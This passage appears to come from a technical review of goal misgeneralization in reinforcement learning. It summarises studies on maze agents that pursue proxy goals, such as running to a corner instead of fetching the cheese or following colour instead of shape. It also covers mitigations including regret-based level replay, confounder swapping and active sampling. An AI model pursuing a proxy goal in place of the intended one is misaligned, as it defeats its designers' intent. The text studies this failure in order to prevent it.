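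Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the test that showed this apparent preference for colour over shape. The program shrinks each picture of the maze from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made line objects disappear completely about half the time, and gems about 20% of the time. If the agent took the gem whenever the line was invisible, and we ignore the invisible gems, a total of 89% means that it took the gem in roughly 78% of the other mazes, which is still a preference for the gem but a weaker one than the total suggests.

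Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, in which every object was visible and had a pure colour. Training an agent took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines a run's random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the training levels.

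The researchers first trained 100 agents on the yellow line. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when they were offered a green line instead of a red one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The explanation they propose lies in how the agent receives colour. A screen image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line by using either channel. On a black background, the objects look like this:

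| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | a line | a line |
| Yellow gem | a gem | a gem |
| Red line | a line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | a line |

An agent that relies on the green channel can't detect the red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to prefer colour. Given the gem and a green line, it can detect both and tends to pick the line, so it appears to prefer shape. An agent that relies on the red channel does the opposite. Both channels work equally well in training, so which one an agent relies on is arbitrary and can change with the seed.

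In the first tests, most agents seemed to rely on green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the mazes' textured backgrounds caused this, because they are not equally bright in all color channels. When they trained new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. The agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

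The rest of the variation suggests that channels don't fully explain what the agents learn, as does an experiment with 100 agents trained on a red line, which appears only in the red channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected all of these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, but the agents split about evenly, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Perhaps some had learned to look for red without green, which would rule out a yellow line because it appears in both channels.

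They also trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three channels. A few behaved unlike any of the others. One was the only capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when the lines were pure red, green or blue. Developers who train a single agent can't tell from its training score whether it is typical or an exception.

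### Training on two goals in a row

These agents all started from random weights. In practice, a system has often been trained before, as language models have, and that training may affect which of the fitting tasks it learns next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this with 298 agents.

Each agent learned to reach an object of one colour and one shape in 8-by-8 mazes. The colours were black, red and blue, and the shapes were a cross, a plus sign, a diamond and a ring. All agents trained on one object for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second object for another 3 million. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

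The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They added a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to reach, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes for each pair.

Training had never required the agents to choose consistently between such pairs. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

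P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agents would prefer in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct in 89.73% of cases, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even among objects they had never seen in training.

Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of other colours to other red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and showed only a weak preference for diamonds. Of all the features, crosses had the most influence. Black had the least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

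In two-stage training, agents kept some of the preferences they had learned from the first goal. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds, although its second goal had neither feature. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of goals that shared a feature could also change the result considerably.

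A plausible reason is that the agent already went for red objects when the second stage began, so it reached many red crosses without learning anything about crosses. That left little reward to gain from learning about the shape.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from a description of its training, without looking at the network. They call the method *latent policy gradients*. In place of the network's 4.8 million parameters, it uses a list w of ten hidden numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object with features φ, written as a list of ones and zeros, has the value

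v = φ · S w

where S is a table of numbers called the *saliency matrix*. It sets how strongly each feature affects learning, and it can also make training on one feature change the value of another. When an object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v).

The model then simulates training by adjusting w in small steps to make the agent reach its goal more often. A bonus for randomness, with weight τ, keeps the value from growing forever. If there is no distractor, every step changes w in the same direction, Sᵀφ, and the steps shrink to nothing when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. At that point

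w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · S w) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Training projects the starting list onto the set of lists that give the goal its target value, so it ends at the one in that set closest to where it started.

In an example with two features, colour and shape, the saliencies are 1 and 2 and the target value is 5. The goal has both features, so φ = (1, 1), and w starts at (0, 0). Then Sᵀφ = (1, 2), and its squared length is 1 + 4 = 5. The fraction in the formula is therefore 5/5 = 1, and w becomes (1, 2).

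An object with only the goal's colour now has the value 1 × 1 = 1, and an object with only its shape has 2 × 2 = 4. Saliency counts twice, because a salient feature's hidden number grows faster and also has more effect on the value. When the agent reaches either of the two objects, it chooses the one with the right shape with probability

e⁴ / (e¹ + e⁴) ≈ 95%.

So a feature that is twice as salient can almost completely determine the agent's choice, although the reward in training depended equally on both.

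The formula also explains the effects of two-stage training. Suppose an agent trains on a red diamond and then on a red cross, with a saliency of 1 for red and 2 for each shape. After the first stage, red is worth 1 and diamonds are worth 4. A red cross is therefore already worth 1, so the second stage adds only 4 to reach the target of 5, divided between red and the cross in the same 1-to-4 ratio.

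| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Red diamond | Red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 5 |

In the last row, the agent values red more and the cross less than it does after training on the red cross alone, and it still values the diamond fully. It would choose a red diamond over a red cross about 69% of the time, although it trained on the cross most recently. The second stage contained no diamonds, so valuing them did not reduce the agent's reward.

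Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 numbers to all their agents and compared the model with simpler versions. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, and a perfect prediction has a loss of 0. The last column shows how often each version correctly predicted which object the agent preferred, excluding near-ties.

| Version | Loss | Correct favourites |
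|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 79.0% |
| Ignores the order of the two stages | 0.153 | 78.6% |
| No effects of one feature on another | 0.177 | 75.3% |
| Considers only the last stage | 0.204 | 71.7% |
| Equal probabilities for all outcomes | 0.368 | – |

The full model's accuracy rises to 87.7% when the measure also counts episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Leaving the first training stage out of the model makes its predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages hardly affects them. What an agent has trained on seems to matter more than the order, except in particular cases, such as when goals share a feature. A version of the model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the behavior of agents with two stages far better than chance.

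The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, so it can't describe an agent that values red crosses but neither red things nor crosses in general. Even when Brown and Young fitted separate feature values to each agent's observed choices, the loss was 0.125, compared with 0.092 when every object had its own value, so some of the preferences were evidently for combinations of features.

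They also used only one network design, one training algorithm and small mazes, and trained each agent with a single seed. Given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, the single seed is a reason to be careful with individual cases such as the red diamond. Averages over many agents are more reliable, since exceptions are likely to cancel out.

### Why the studies disagree on colour and shape

Langosco and colleagues found that agents usually followed colour, Brown and Young found that they usually followed shape, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the choice depended on the colour channel and the seed. Brown and Young attribute their result to using a convolutional network, the standard kind for images, because earlier research had found that such networks tend to classify objects by shape. But the other two studies also used convolutional networks, so this can't be the whole explanation.

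The size of the objects probably matters. In the largest of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a visible line or gem was only one to four coloured pixels, which leaves almost no shape to recognize. Brown and Young drew each object in a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The colours also matter. A yellow goal next to a red line favours colour if the agent relies on the green channel, whereas none of Brown and Young's training colours combined two channels. The networks also differed in depth, with 15 convolutional layers in the first two studies and 3 in Brown and Young's.

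There may be no general answer to whether agents learn to favour colour or shape, since even within one study it depends on the particular colour and shape. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the strength of a feature is 8.9 for crosses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. By these figures, agents should favour shape after training on a red cross and colour after training on a red diamond, which is what Brown and Young observed.

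Designers who want the agent to seek crosses of any colour can add an unrewarded red ring to the training mazes, alongside the rewarded red cross. They then don't have to predict which feature the network will favour. In Brown and Young's model, if all values start at zero and all saliencies are equal, the first training step with the ring raises the value of crosses twice as much as the value of red, and lowers the value of rings. Without the ring, it would raise the values of red and crosses equally.

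## Training on the worst case when few levels separate the tasks

Adding a red ring to the mazes helps only if the designers suspect the agent might learn to seek red things. When nobody has guessed the proxy task, the level generator may still produce a few separating levels by chance, but an agent that fails in them loses so little reward that training hardly corrects it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. A program can look for such levels without knowing the proxy task.

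### One separating level in a thousand

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the corner gets nothing in the remaining maze, so its average reward is 0.001 below the best possible. Training rarely finds the best policy exactly. If the designers accept any policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best, they will accept this one. But its regret in the worst maze is 1, a hundred times the tolerance.

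These two figures correspond to two training objectives. Write V(π, θ) for the average total reward of policy π in level θ. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for *maximum expected value*:

max over π of the average of V(π, θ) over the training levels

*Minimax expected regret*, an idea from the statistician Leonard Savage, aims for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

min over π of max over θ of [ V(best policy for θ, θ) − V(π, θ) ]

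The second formula doesn't depend on how often a level occurs in training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues count a level as separating only if some policy that is optimal for the proxy task loses more than a set amount, C, on the intended task. This definition is slightly narrower than one based on a difference in rewards. It excludes the corridor level with the coin on square 5, where an agent that walks to the end picks up the coin anyway.

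The first theorem concerns ordinary training. Let α be the share of separating levels in training and β the larger share after training, and scale the rewards so that each episode's total is between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than the tolerance ε, some policy within ε of the best training average will pursue the proxy task perfectly after training and lose more than βC. For example, if 90% of the later mazes have reachable cheese outside the corner, an agent that runs to the corner and stays there loses about 0.9 per maze. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists within the tolerance. Whether training finds it depends on inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't address.

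By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret loses at most ε on average afterwards, whatever the mix of levels. If the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero loses at most ε in any level, and therefore at most ε on average. Conversely, any policy that loses at most ε on average under every possible mix has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

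The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything. Suppose some levels hide the coin behind one of two identical doors and leave time to open only one. The best an agent can do is choose at random, which gives a regret of 0.5 in each of these levels. Training for minimax regret then gives the agent no incentive to reduce its regret below 0.5 anywhere else, even in levels where the coin is in plain view. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement by Beukman and colleagues (2024) that keeps reducing regret in the other levels once it can't be reduced further in the worst ones.

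### Finding the levels and replaying them

Methods that automatically choose or build training levels as the agent learns are usually called *unsupervised environment design*. According to *SPADE* (2026), a paper on computer-generated training environments, PAIRED (2020) was the first method to use regret for this. In PAIRED, one network builds levels and two agents play them. The builder is trained to maximize how much the second agent's return exceeds the first's. An impossible level leaves no gap between the agents, so the builder gets no reward for it.

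Abdel Sadek and colleagues use two later methods, which store promising levels in a buffer. The simpler one, *robust prioritized level replay* or PLR, alternates between searching and training:

1. In about two rounds out of three, the program draws a batch of new levels from the ordinary generator and runs the current policy in them. It estimates the policy's regret in each level but doesn't train on them.
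2. It keeps the levels with the highest regret in the buffer, which holds 4,096.
3. In the remaining rounds, it draws levels from the buffer, favouring those with high regret, trains the policy on them and updates the estimates.

Suppose the agent has learned to run to the corner, and the program draws a maze with the cheese 20 steps from the start. A slight discount for delay makes the best possible return about 0.98. The agent gets 0, so its regret is about 0.98, while its regret in ordinary mazes is close to zero by now. The new maze enters the buffer near the top of the ranking, so the agent trains on it repeatedly. Once the agent learns to fetch the cheese there, its regret on that maze falls and other levels take priority.

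The second method, ACCEL, also edits levels. After each training round, it makes 12 random changes, such as removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, to each level it has just used, and keeps the edited levels with high regret. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't move the cheese, so ACCEL couldn't turn an ordinary maze into a separating one, though it could turn one separating maze into hundreds.

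This ability to multiply levels matters when separating levels are very rare. With the settings in the paper, PLR draws roughly three million new mazes in a run of 200 million training steps. About 3,000 of those mazes separate the tasks if the rate is one in 1,000, but only about 30 do if it is one in 100,000.

### Three kinds of maze

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the methods on 13-by-13 grids, two of them modelled on Langosco and colleagues' cheese and key mazes. They varied the share of separating levels from one in 100,000 to one in 10. For comparison, they trained agents on levels drawn at random from the same mixture, a method called *domain randomization*. They tested every agent on levels from the separating generator.

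| Maze | Most training levels | Separating levels | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

When a smaller share of the training levels separated the tasks, the agents trained by domain randomization still did well in ordinary levels. In levels that separated the tasks, they went to the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys, so they had kept their abilities but were pursuing the proxy task. The 10% figure is surprisingly high, given how much moving the coin in 2% of levels had helped in CoinRun.

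In the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels separated the tasks, and some succeeded at lower shares. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers could calculate because these mazes are small enough to solve. It was robust in all three kinds of maze at every nonzero share tested, down to one in 100,000.

The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run because they also play levels they don't train on. But the extra time alone doesn't explain their advantage. In the dish mazes, the researchers extended domain randomization from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. This helped when one level in 1,000 separated the tasks. When fewer levels did, the agents still did worse than most of the regret-based ones had after 200 million steps.

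The dish mazes also show how inductive bias affects the different training methods. The agent's input marked the cheese in one channel and the dish in six identical ones, which made the dish easier to learn about. With only one channel for the dish, even domain randomization was fairly robust when a low share of levels separated the tasks. Adding channels made it much less robust but hardly affected the regret-based methods. The extra channels biased the network toward the proxy task, but the program that chose the levels could still detect the agent's failures.

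The resulting policies still weren't perfect. When the researchers kept the walls and the starting point fixed and tried the cheese in 122 positions, some agents failed to fetch it from some of them. Also, no method can replay a separating level that never appears. When the share of separating levels was zero, ACCEL succeeded only in a version whose edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests.

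### When the program misjudges regret

Calculating exact regret requires the best possible return in each level. For the cheese task, the researchers found the shortest path. For keys and chests, their program compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting items. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) calls exact regret intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy, which training is meant to find.

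Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also tried an estimate that works without solving the level:

estimated regret = highest return so far in this level − current average return

If the agent has never reached the cheese in a maze, both numbers are zero, so the estimate is zero too. The program then overlooks a maze where the agent fails completely. The estimate works only if the agent sometimes succeeds by accident, which is fairly likely when it has to find one piece of cheese in a small maze.

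An agent is less likely to achieve a high return by chance when it has to open three chests among ten keys. In the key mazes, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization. The levels that separate the tasks contained few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high return there, and the program underestimated how much return the agent was missing. ACCEL's edits seem to have made matters worse by creating more of the levels that the faulty estimate favoured.

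More recent work on this weakness includes *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). *Dreaming in Code* uses a different score, *learnability*, which favours levels that the agent solves some of the time. This is sensible for choosing levels of the right difficulty, but it may be poor for finding a proxy task. An agent that always runs to the corner never solves a maze with the cheese at the other end, so that maze would get a low score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

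Even with exact regret, the theorem applies only if training gets close to the minimax policy. According to *SPADE*, a 2025 analysis proved that a version of environment design converges to a "first-order" equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either the agent or the program that chooses the levels. The agent could still run to the corner at such an equilibrium if only a large change to its policy would make it do better.

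### Why regret and not the lowest reward?

Training on the levels where the agent earns least is simpler because it doesn't require knowing the best possible return, but it favors impossible levels, where the agent always earns the least. *COvolve* (2026) describes an adversary that chooses levels this way. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this approach in the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels in the buffer, compared with 18% of the ordinary generator's levels. The agents got almost no reward to learn from and did badly even with the cheese in the corner.

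*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies worst-case training to language models, with several sources of training data in place of levels. Its title uses "regret" differently, to mean how far the training procedure falls short of the ideal minimax solution. The model itself is trained to reduce its highest loss on any source, so a source on which no model can do well might dominate training, as the impossible mazes did.

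Regret also has a drawback, because it treats equal shortfalls alike. Suppose the best possible return in one level is 10 and the agent gets 9, while in another the best possible return is 0 and the agent gets −1 by breaking a vase. Its regret is 1 in both levels, although it did a lot of good in the first and only harm in the second.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to measuring performance against the best case for this reason. They use two other reference points. The *baseline value* V₀ is what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and the *orthogonal value* V⊥ is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. A result V is catastrophic to degree η if

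V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V₀

In their example, a grid in which people have already brought about a fairly good state, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0. An agent that lowers the value to 3.9 has undone half of what people had to lose. This definition suggests that designers with limited time should look first at the separating levels where the proxy task does harm, even if the regret is larger elsewhere, but it doesn't offer a training method.

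### Swapping day and night

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, also train for a worst case, here caused by a change in a hidden confounder. In their main example, a simulated car meets heavy traffic by day and empty roads in the evening. The sun and people's daily routines produce this pattern, and the car observes neither. A policy could slow down for daylight instead of for other cars without losing reward in training, but it would be unprepared for a busy road at night.

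They model this as a *robust state-confounded Markov decision process*, or RSC-MDP. At each step, a hidden variable c is drawn from a distribution P, and the next state depends on the current state, the action and c. The reward depends only on the state and the action. The aim is to find the policy with the best guaranteed return:

max over π of min over P within distance σ of the training distribution of E[ total reward ]

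Earlier robust methods allowed for small random errors in how the environment responds. Changing c instead shifts several features together, so it can produce heavy traffic at night without producing impossible scenes such as a car inside a wall.

Ding and colleagues prove that the difference can be large, using an example with two actions. In training, c is always 0 and the first action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. If c is 1, only the second action does. When c may change a lot, choosing between the actions by coin toss gives the best guarantee. Over 100 steps, its expected return is 50.5 whatever c is. The older kind of robust policy always takes the first action, and its return can fall to 25.75 or less. But if c stays at 0, that policy earns 100, so protecting against the shift with a coin toss gives up almost half the return in this example.

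Their algorithm, RSC-SAC, changes the recorded data instead of searching for the worst P, because nobody knows what the confounder is. For some records, it picks one feature at random and replaces its value with the value from another record, chosen to differ as much as possible in that feature and as little as possible in the others. This might put daylight into an evening scene with an empty road. A learned model then predicts the next state and the reward, with a penalty for using more inputs than it needs. The agent trains on a mixture of real and altered records.

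The researchers built four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks, then broke a correlation in each. In the table, a score of 1 equals a standard agent's score before the correlation was broken.

| What went together in training | Standard agent after the change | RSC-SAC after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight and heavy traffic | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Another car's presence and aggressive driving | 0.13 | 1.02 |
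| Crossing pedestrians and a green light | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Type of vehicle and its speed | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Colour of a cube and its side of the table | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Positions of a cube and a plate | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Shape of a dirty patch and position of a cube | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Distance of a door and height of its handle | 0.08 | 0.61 |

The standard agent averaged 0.40 and RSC-SAC averaged 0.91. RSC-SAC also scored at least 0.92 on every task before the change. Agents trained with random noise, as in the older robust methods, sometimes did worse than the standard agent.

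Penalizing the standard agent for using many inputs helped in the four tasks where one of the two features, such as the cube's colour, is irrelevant. It didn't help in the other four, where both features matter and only their combination is new. For example, a robot needs to know both where the door is and how high the handle is, so it can't solve the task with one of them hidden.

The share of altered records also matters. Altering 20% to 70% of them worked well, and altering 1% gave no protection. When more than 80% were altered, the agent did badly both before and after the change. Swapping values can break a real causal link. The researchers tested the algorithm only on states described by at most 110 numbers, not on images.

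### A generator and a reward that can tell the tasks apart

Both approaches can use only the situations available to them. RSC-SAC recombines values that already occur in its records, so it needs both day and night to occur in training, even if each always comes with the same traffic. If every maze had the cheese in the top left corner, RSC-SAC would have no other position to swap in. Replay is also limited to the levels the generator can produce. Designers don't have to know which levels separate the tasks, but they do have to let the generator vary the relevant feature, such as the cheese's position. A generator that randomizes only the walls will never produce a level that separates the tasks.

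Language models may widen the range of environments. *COvolve* uses them to generate both environments and policies, and a model might well generate a level with the cheese moved without a designer suggesting it. Someone or something then has to decide what earns a reward in each new environment.

That reward has to be right in the rarest levels, which designers are least likely to have checked. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is. Suppose instead that a programming error in one maze out of 1,000 gives the reward for reaching the corner although the cheese is elsewhere. The error would have little effect on ordinary training. But an agent that fetches the cheese would earn nothing in those mazes, so a program that looks for high regret would replay them until the agent learned to go to the corner.

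In RSC-SAC, a model trained on the original data predicts the reward for an altered record. If brightness and traffic always went together in that data, the model can't determine which of them the reward depends on. The penalty for using unnecessary inputs pushes it to rely on just one, and its selection was evidently good enough in these eight tasks, but the reward model still has the same ambiguity that the agent had originally.

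## Agents that explore too little or learn from fixed data

Generating levels with the cheese in different places helps only if the agent's training data include what happens when the cheese moves. An agent that explores too little may never encounter the situations that separate the cause of reward from things that only correlate with it, even if the environment contains many of them. If the agent learns from recordings, whoever made them may have encountered too few of these situations, or may have acted on information the recordings leave out.

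### Habits that hide the evidence

In a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze, an agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for every step. The agent always sees its own location and can remember earlier observations.

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) uses this maze to show how an agent can create its own spurious feature. A skilled agent takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From the second step on, its location reveals the signal, so the agent can forget the signal without losing any reward. It always earns +1 when it reaches the green goal by its usual path, but if it were placed there by an intervention, do(location = green goal), it could earn +1 or −1, because either signal might have come first.

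Early in training, when the agent still wandered the maze, "go to the goal that matches the signal" and "go to the end of the path you are on" earned different rewards. As the agent improved, the two tasks earned the same reward. The maze and the reward function had not changed, but the agent no longer visited the places where the tasks differ.

To test for this, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a common method that learns only from what the current policy has just done, at first improved in the icy maze, then got worse once they had settled on the same paths. Agents trained with DQN, which stores past experience in a *replay buffer* and keeps learning from it, still found the right goal when the buffer held 100,000 steps. A buffer of 10,000 steps was too small, because it soon held only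 recent trips along the same two paths.

DQN agents with the small buffer also did better if they kept taking a random action 10% of the time, as did PPO agents if 20% of their actions were replaced with random ones. But random actions weren't enough in another maze, Key2Door.

In Key2Door, an agent must fetch a key at the left end of a corridor and then open a door at the right end. Suau later calculated how often an agent holds the key when it stands on square 6, beside the door. This frequency depends on how often the agent picks the best action on the way.

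| Chance of picking the best action | Chance of holding the key on square 6 | Advantage of going right with the key | Advantage of going right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Even an agent that moves at random usually has the key by the time it reaches the door. At 90%, it could learn that the key matters from only about one visit in a thousand. If it then starts an episode on square 6 without the key, it may walk straight to the door and earn nothing.

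The last two columns show a partial remedy. PPO and similar methods make an action more likely in proportion to a score. If the score is the return that follows, going right with the key scores 1 and going right without it scores 0, so the update doesn't correct the mistake. The score can instead be the *advantage*, which is the return minus the average return in what the network treats as the same state. A network that has begun to ignore the key treats all visits to square 6 as the same state, so the rare visit without the key gets a large negative score and the common visit with it gets a score close to zero.

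In three small mazes, agents trained on advantages coped with being forced off their usual paths, while agents trained on raw returns did badly. Many versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch of data, which cancels the benefit, and Suau suspects that this is why the PPO agents in the earlier study failed. Training on advantages isn't guaranteed to work, and it can't correct mistakes in situations the agent never encounters in training.

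### Testing a hypothesis by acting on it

Lyle, Zhang and colleagues had already argued in a 2021 workshop paper, *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, that agents that gather their own data can be causally confused. Many researchers had assumed they couldn't be, since such agents can experiment. Lyle and colleagues attributed the confusion to the policy that collects the data, because it determines which correlations the agent has a chance to break.

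One of their tasks was a simple traffic simulation, which other researchers later adapted. The agent drives along a row of squares behind other vehicles and has to pass a traffic light to reach its goal. As long as the vehicle in front obeys the light, "stop at a red light" and "stop when the vehicle in front stops" produce the same actions. The rules produce different actions when the agent is first in the queue at a red light, or when the vehicle in front ignores the light.

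Some learning algorithms come with a proof that they explore enough. A *PAC-MDP* algorithm (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") will, with high probability, come within a small margin of the best achievable return on all but a limited number of steps. Lyle and colleagues found that even these algorithms become causally confused when they explore too little.

A possible reason is that the guarantee counts mistakes only on the steps the agent actually takes, so an algorithm can satisfy it by doing well wherever its own policy leads. Once an agent in Key2Door always fetches the key, it makes no more mistakes, regardless of how it would act if placed beside the door without the key. The guarantee covers only reward in training, and a causally confused agent can still earn the full reward there.

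Lyle and colleagues address this with an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses through interaction with the environment. According to *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022), the strategy forces the agent to visit states that challenge the spurious correlations it may have learned. In the traffic task, the agent would look for a red light with no vehicle in front. An agent that only brakes and accelerates at random in the middle of a queue could go thousands of episodes without finding out which rule is right. According to *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), most exploration methods in reinforcement learning don't form or test causal hypotheses, whereas children can draw causal conclusions from as early as 18 months.

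The strategy avoided causal confusion better than existing methods on a range of tasks. But an agent can test only what its actions can bring about, so the car in California still couldn't change the sky. Some tests are also dangerous, such as driving through a red light to learn whether the light matters.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argue that when an agent learns from its own experience, nothing hidden can influence both its actions and its rewards, because the agent has access to everything its actions were based on. What it observes after an action therefore shows the effect of that action:

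P(reward | state, action) = P(reward | state, do(action))

This is compatible with the other results because they concern different interventions. In Key2Door, the agent is correct about what moving right does in the states it visits, but wrong about do(location), which is what would happen if something put it on square 6 by another route. Acting protects an agent from hidden confounders of its own actions, but the agent may still not know which part of the state made an action work.

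An agent that learns from other people's recordings loses even the first protection. Schulte and Poupart give the example of a hockey player who decides whether to shoot based partly on an injury, which also affects the chance of a goal. The player knows about the injury, but a coach who studies the game from outside may not. If fit players both shoot and score more often, the coach will overestimate how much shooting would raise an injured player's chance of scoring. Recordings can mislead even when they include every cause, because the informative moments are rare.

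### Choosing which records to train on

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent can't try anything out, but its designers can choose which steps it trains on most often, as Gupta, Rudner and colleagues did in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023).

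They recorded 7,000 episodes of a version of the traffic task. In most, the light stayed green. In some, it was red and the agent waited behind another vehicle. The agent was first in line when the light turned red in only a couple of episodes. They also added a tile to the corner of the picture that, like a brake light, flashed yellow whenever the vehicle in front was stopped. The proxy "stop when the tile is yellow" gave the right action for 98% of the records.

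The agents learned by conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the records, because their results can't be checked. Gupta and colleagues tested the agents in four situations, including a yellow tile with a green light and a clear road, and a red light with no yellow tile. When training drew records at random, the agents needed four times as many steps to master these situations as agents whose pictures had no tile. They did eventually master them, probably because once a network predicts the common cases almost perfectly, most of its remaining error comes from the rare ones.

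*Active sampling* speeds this up by selecting informative records without requiring anyone to name the spurious feature. The researchers trained several value networks on the same data and measured how much they disagreed about an action's advantage. They compared advantages because two networks' values can all differ by a constant and still lead to the same actions. The program then sampled each record with probability proportional to the networks' disagreement.

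Suppose 2% of the records separate the tasks, and the networks disagree 20 times as much about those as about the rest. The separating records then make up

0.02 × 20 / (0.02 × 20 + 0.98) ≈ 29%

of what the agent trains on. With this kind of sampling, agents in the traffic task learned about as well as if the tile hadn't been there. Choosing records by the size of the network's prediction error also worked, but the results varied more between training runs.

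Gupta and colleagues also recorded 6,000 episodes in mazes with the goal in the top right corner, as in Langosco and colleagues' cheese experiment, and 200 with the goal in a random place. Active sampling matched random sampling's best score on randomly placed goals in half as many steps, but the final scores were similar. The agents that learned more slowly could still find their way to the corner of difficult mazes, so they lacked the right goal rather than the ability to navigate.

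The agents' scores on mazes with the goal in the corner stopped improving after 10,000 to 20,000 steps. A designer who tested only on these mazes, which made up most of the training data, would have stopped training then, while the agents were still confused about the goal.

The benefit was larger in the racing game Enduro, with the previous action shown on the screen as in the imitation experiments. Active sampling scored about 40% higher than random sampling. It also scored higher with 70% of the data than random sampling did with all of it, so collecting more recordings of the same kind would have helped less than choosing among them.

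Enduro was one of only a few games that showed causal confusion among the 20 Atari games in which the researchers printed the previous action. Clones were misled more widely, perhaps because they only had to predict the expert's action, while these agents also had to predict the reward that followed it.

Active sampling depends on good estimates of uncertainty. For example, a group of three networks learned faster when a group of ten chose its records. Like the replay of high-regret levels, active sampling can also keep favoring a record with a random or mistaken reward, because that record can look informative forever. It can only emphasize records that exist, so no sampling method would have helped if no episode had shown the agent alone at a red light.

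### Changing one feature and comparing policies

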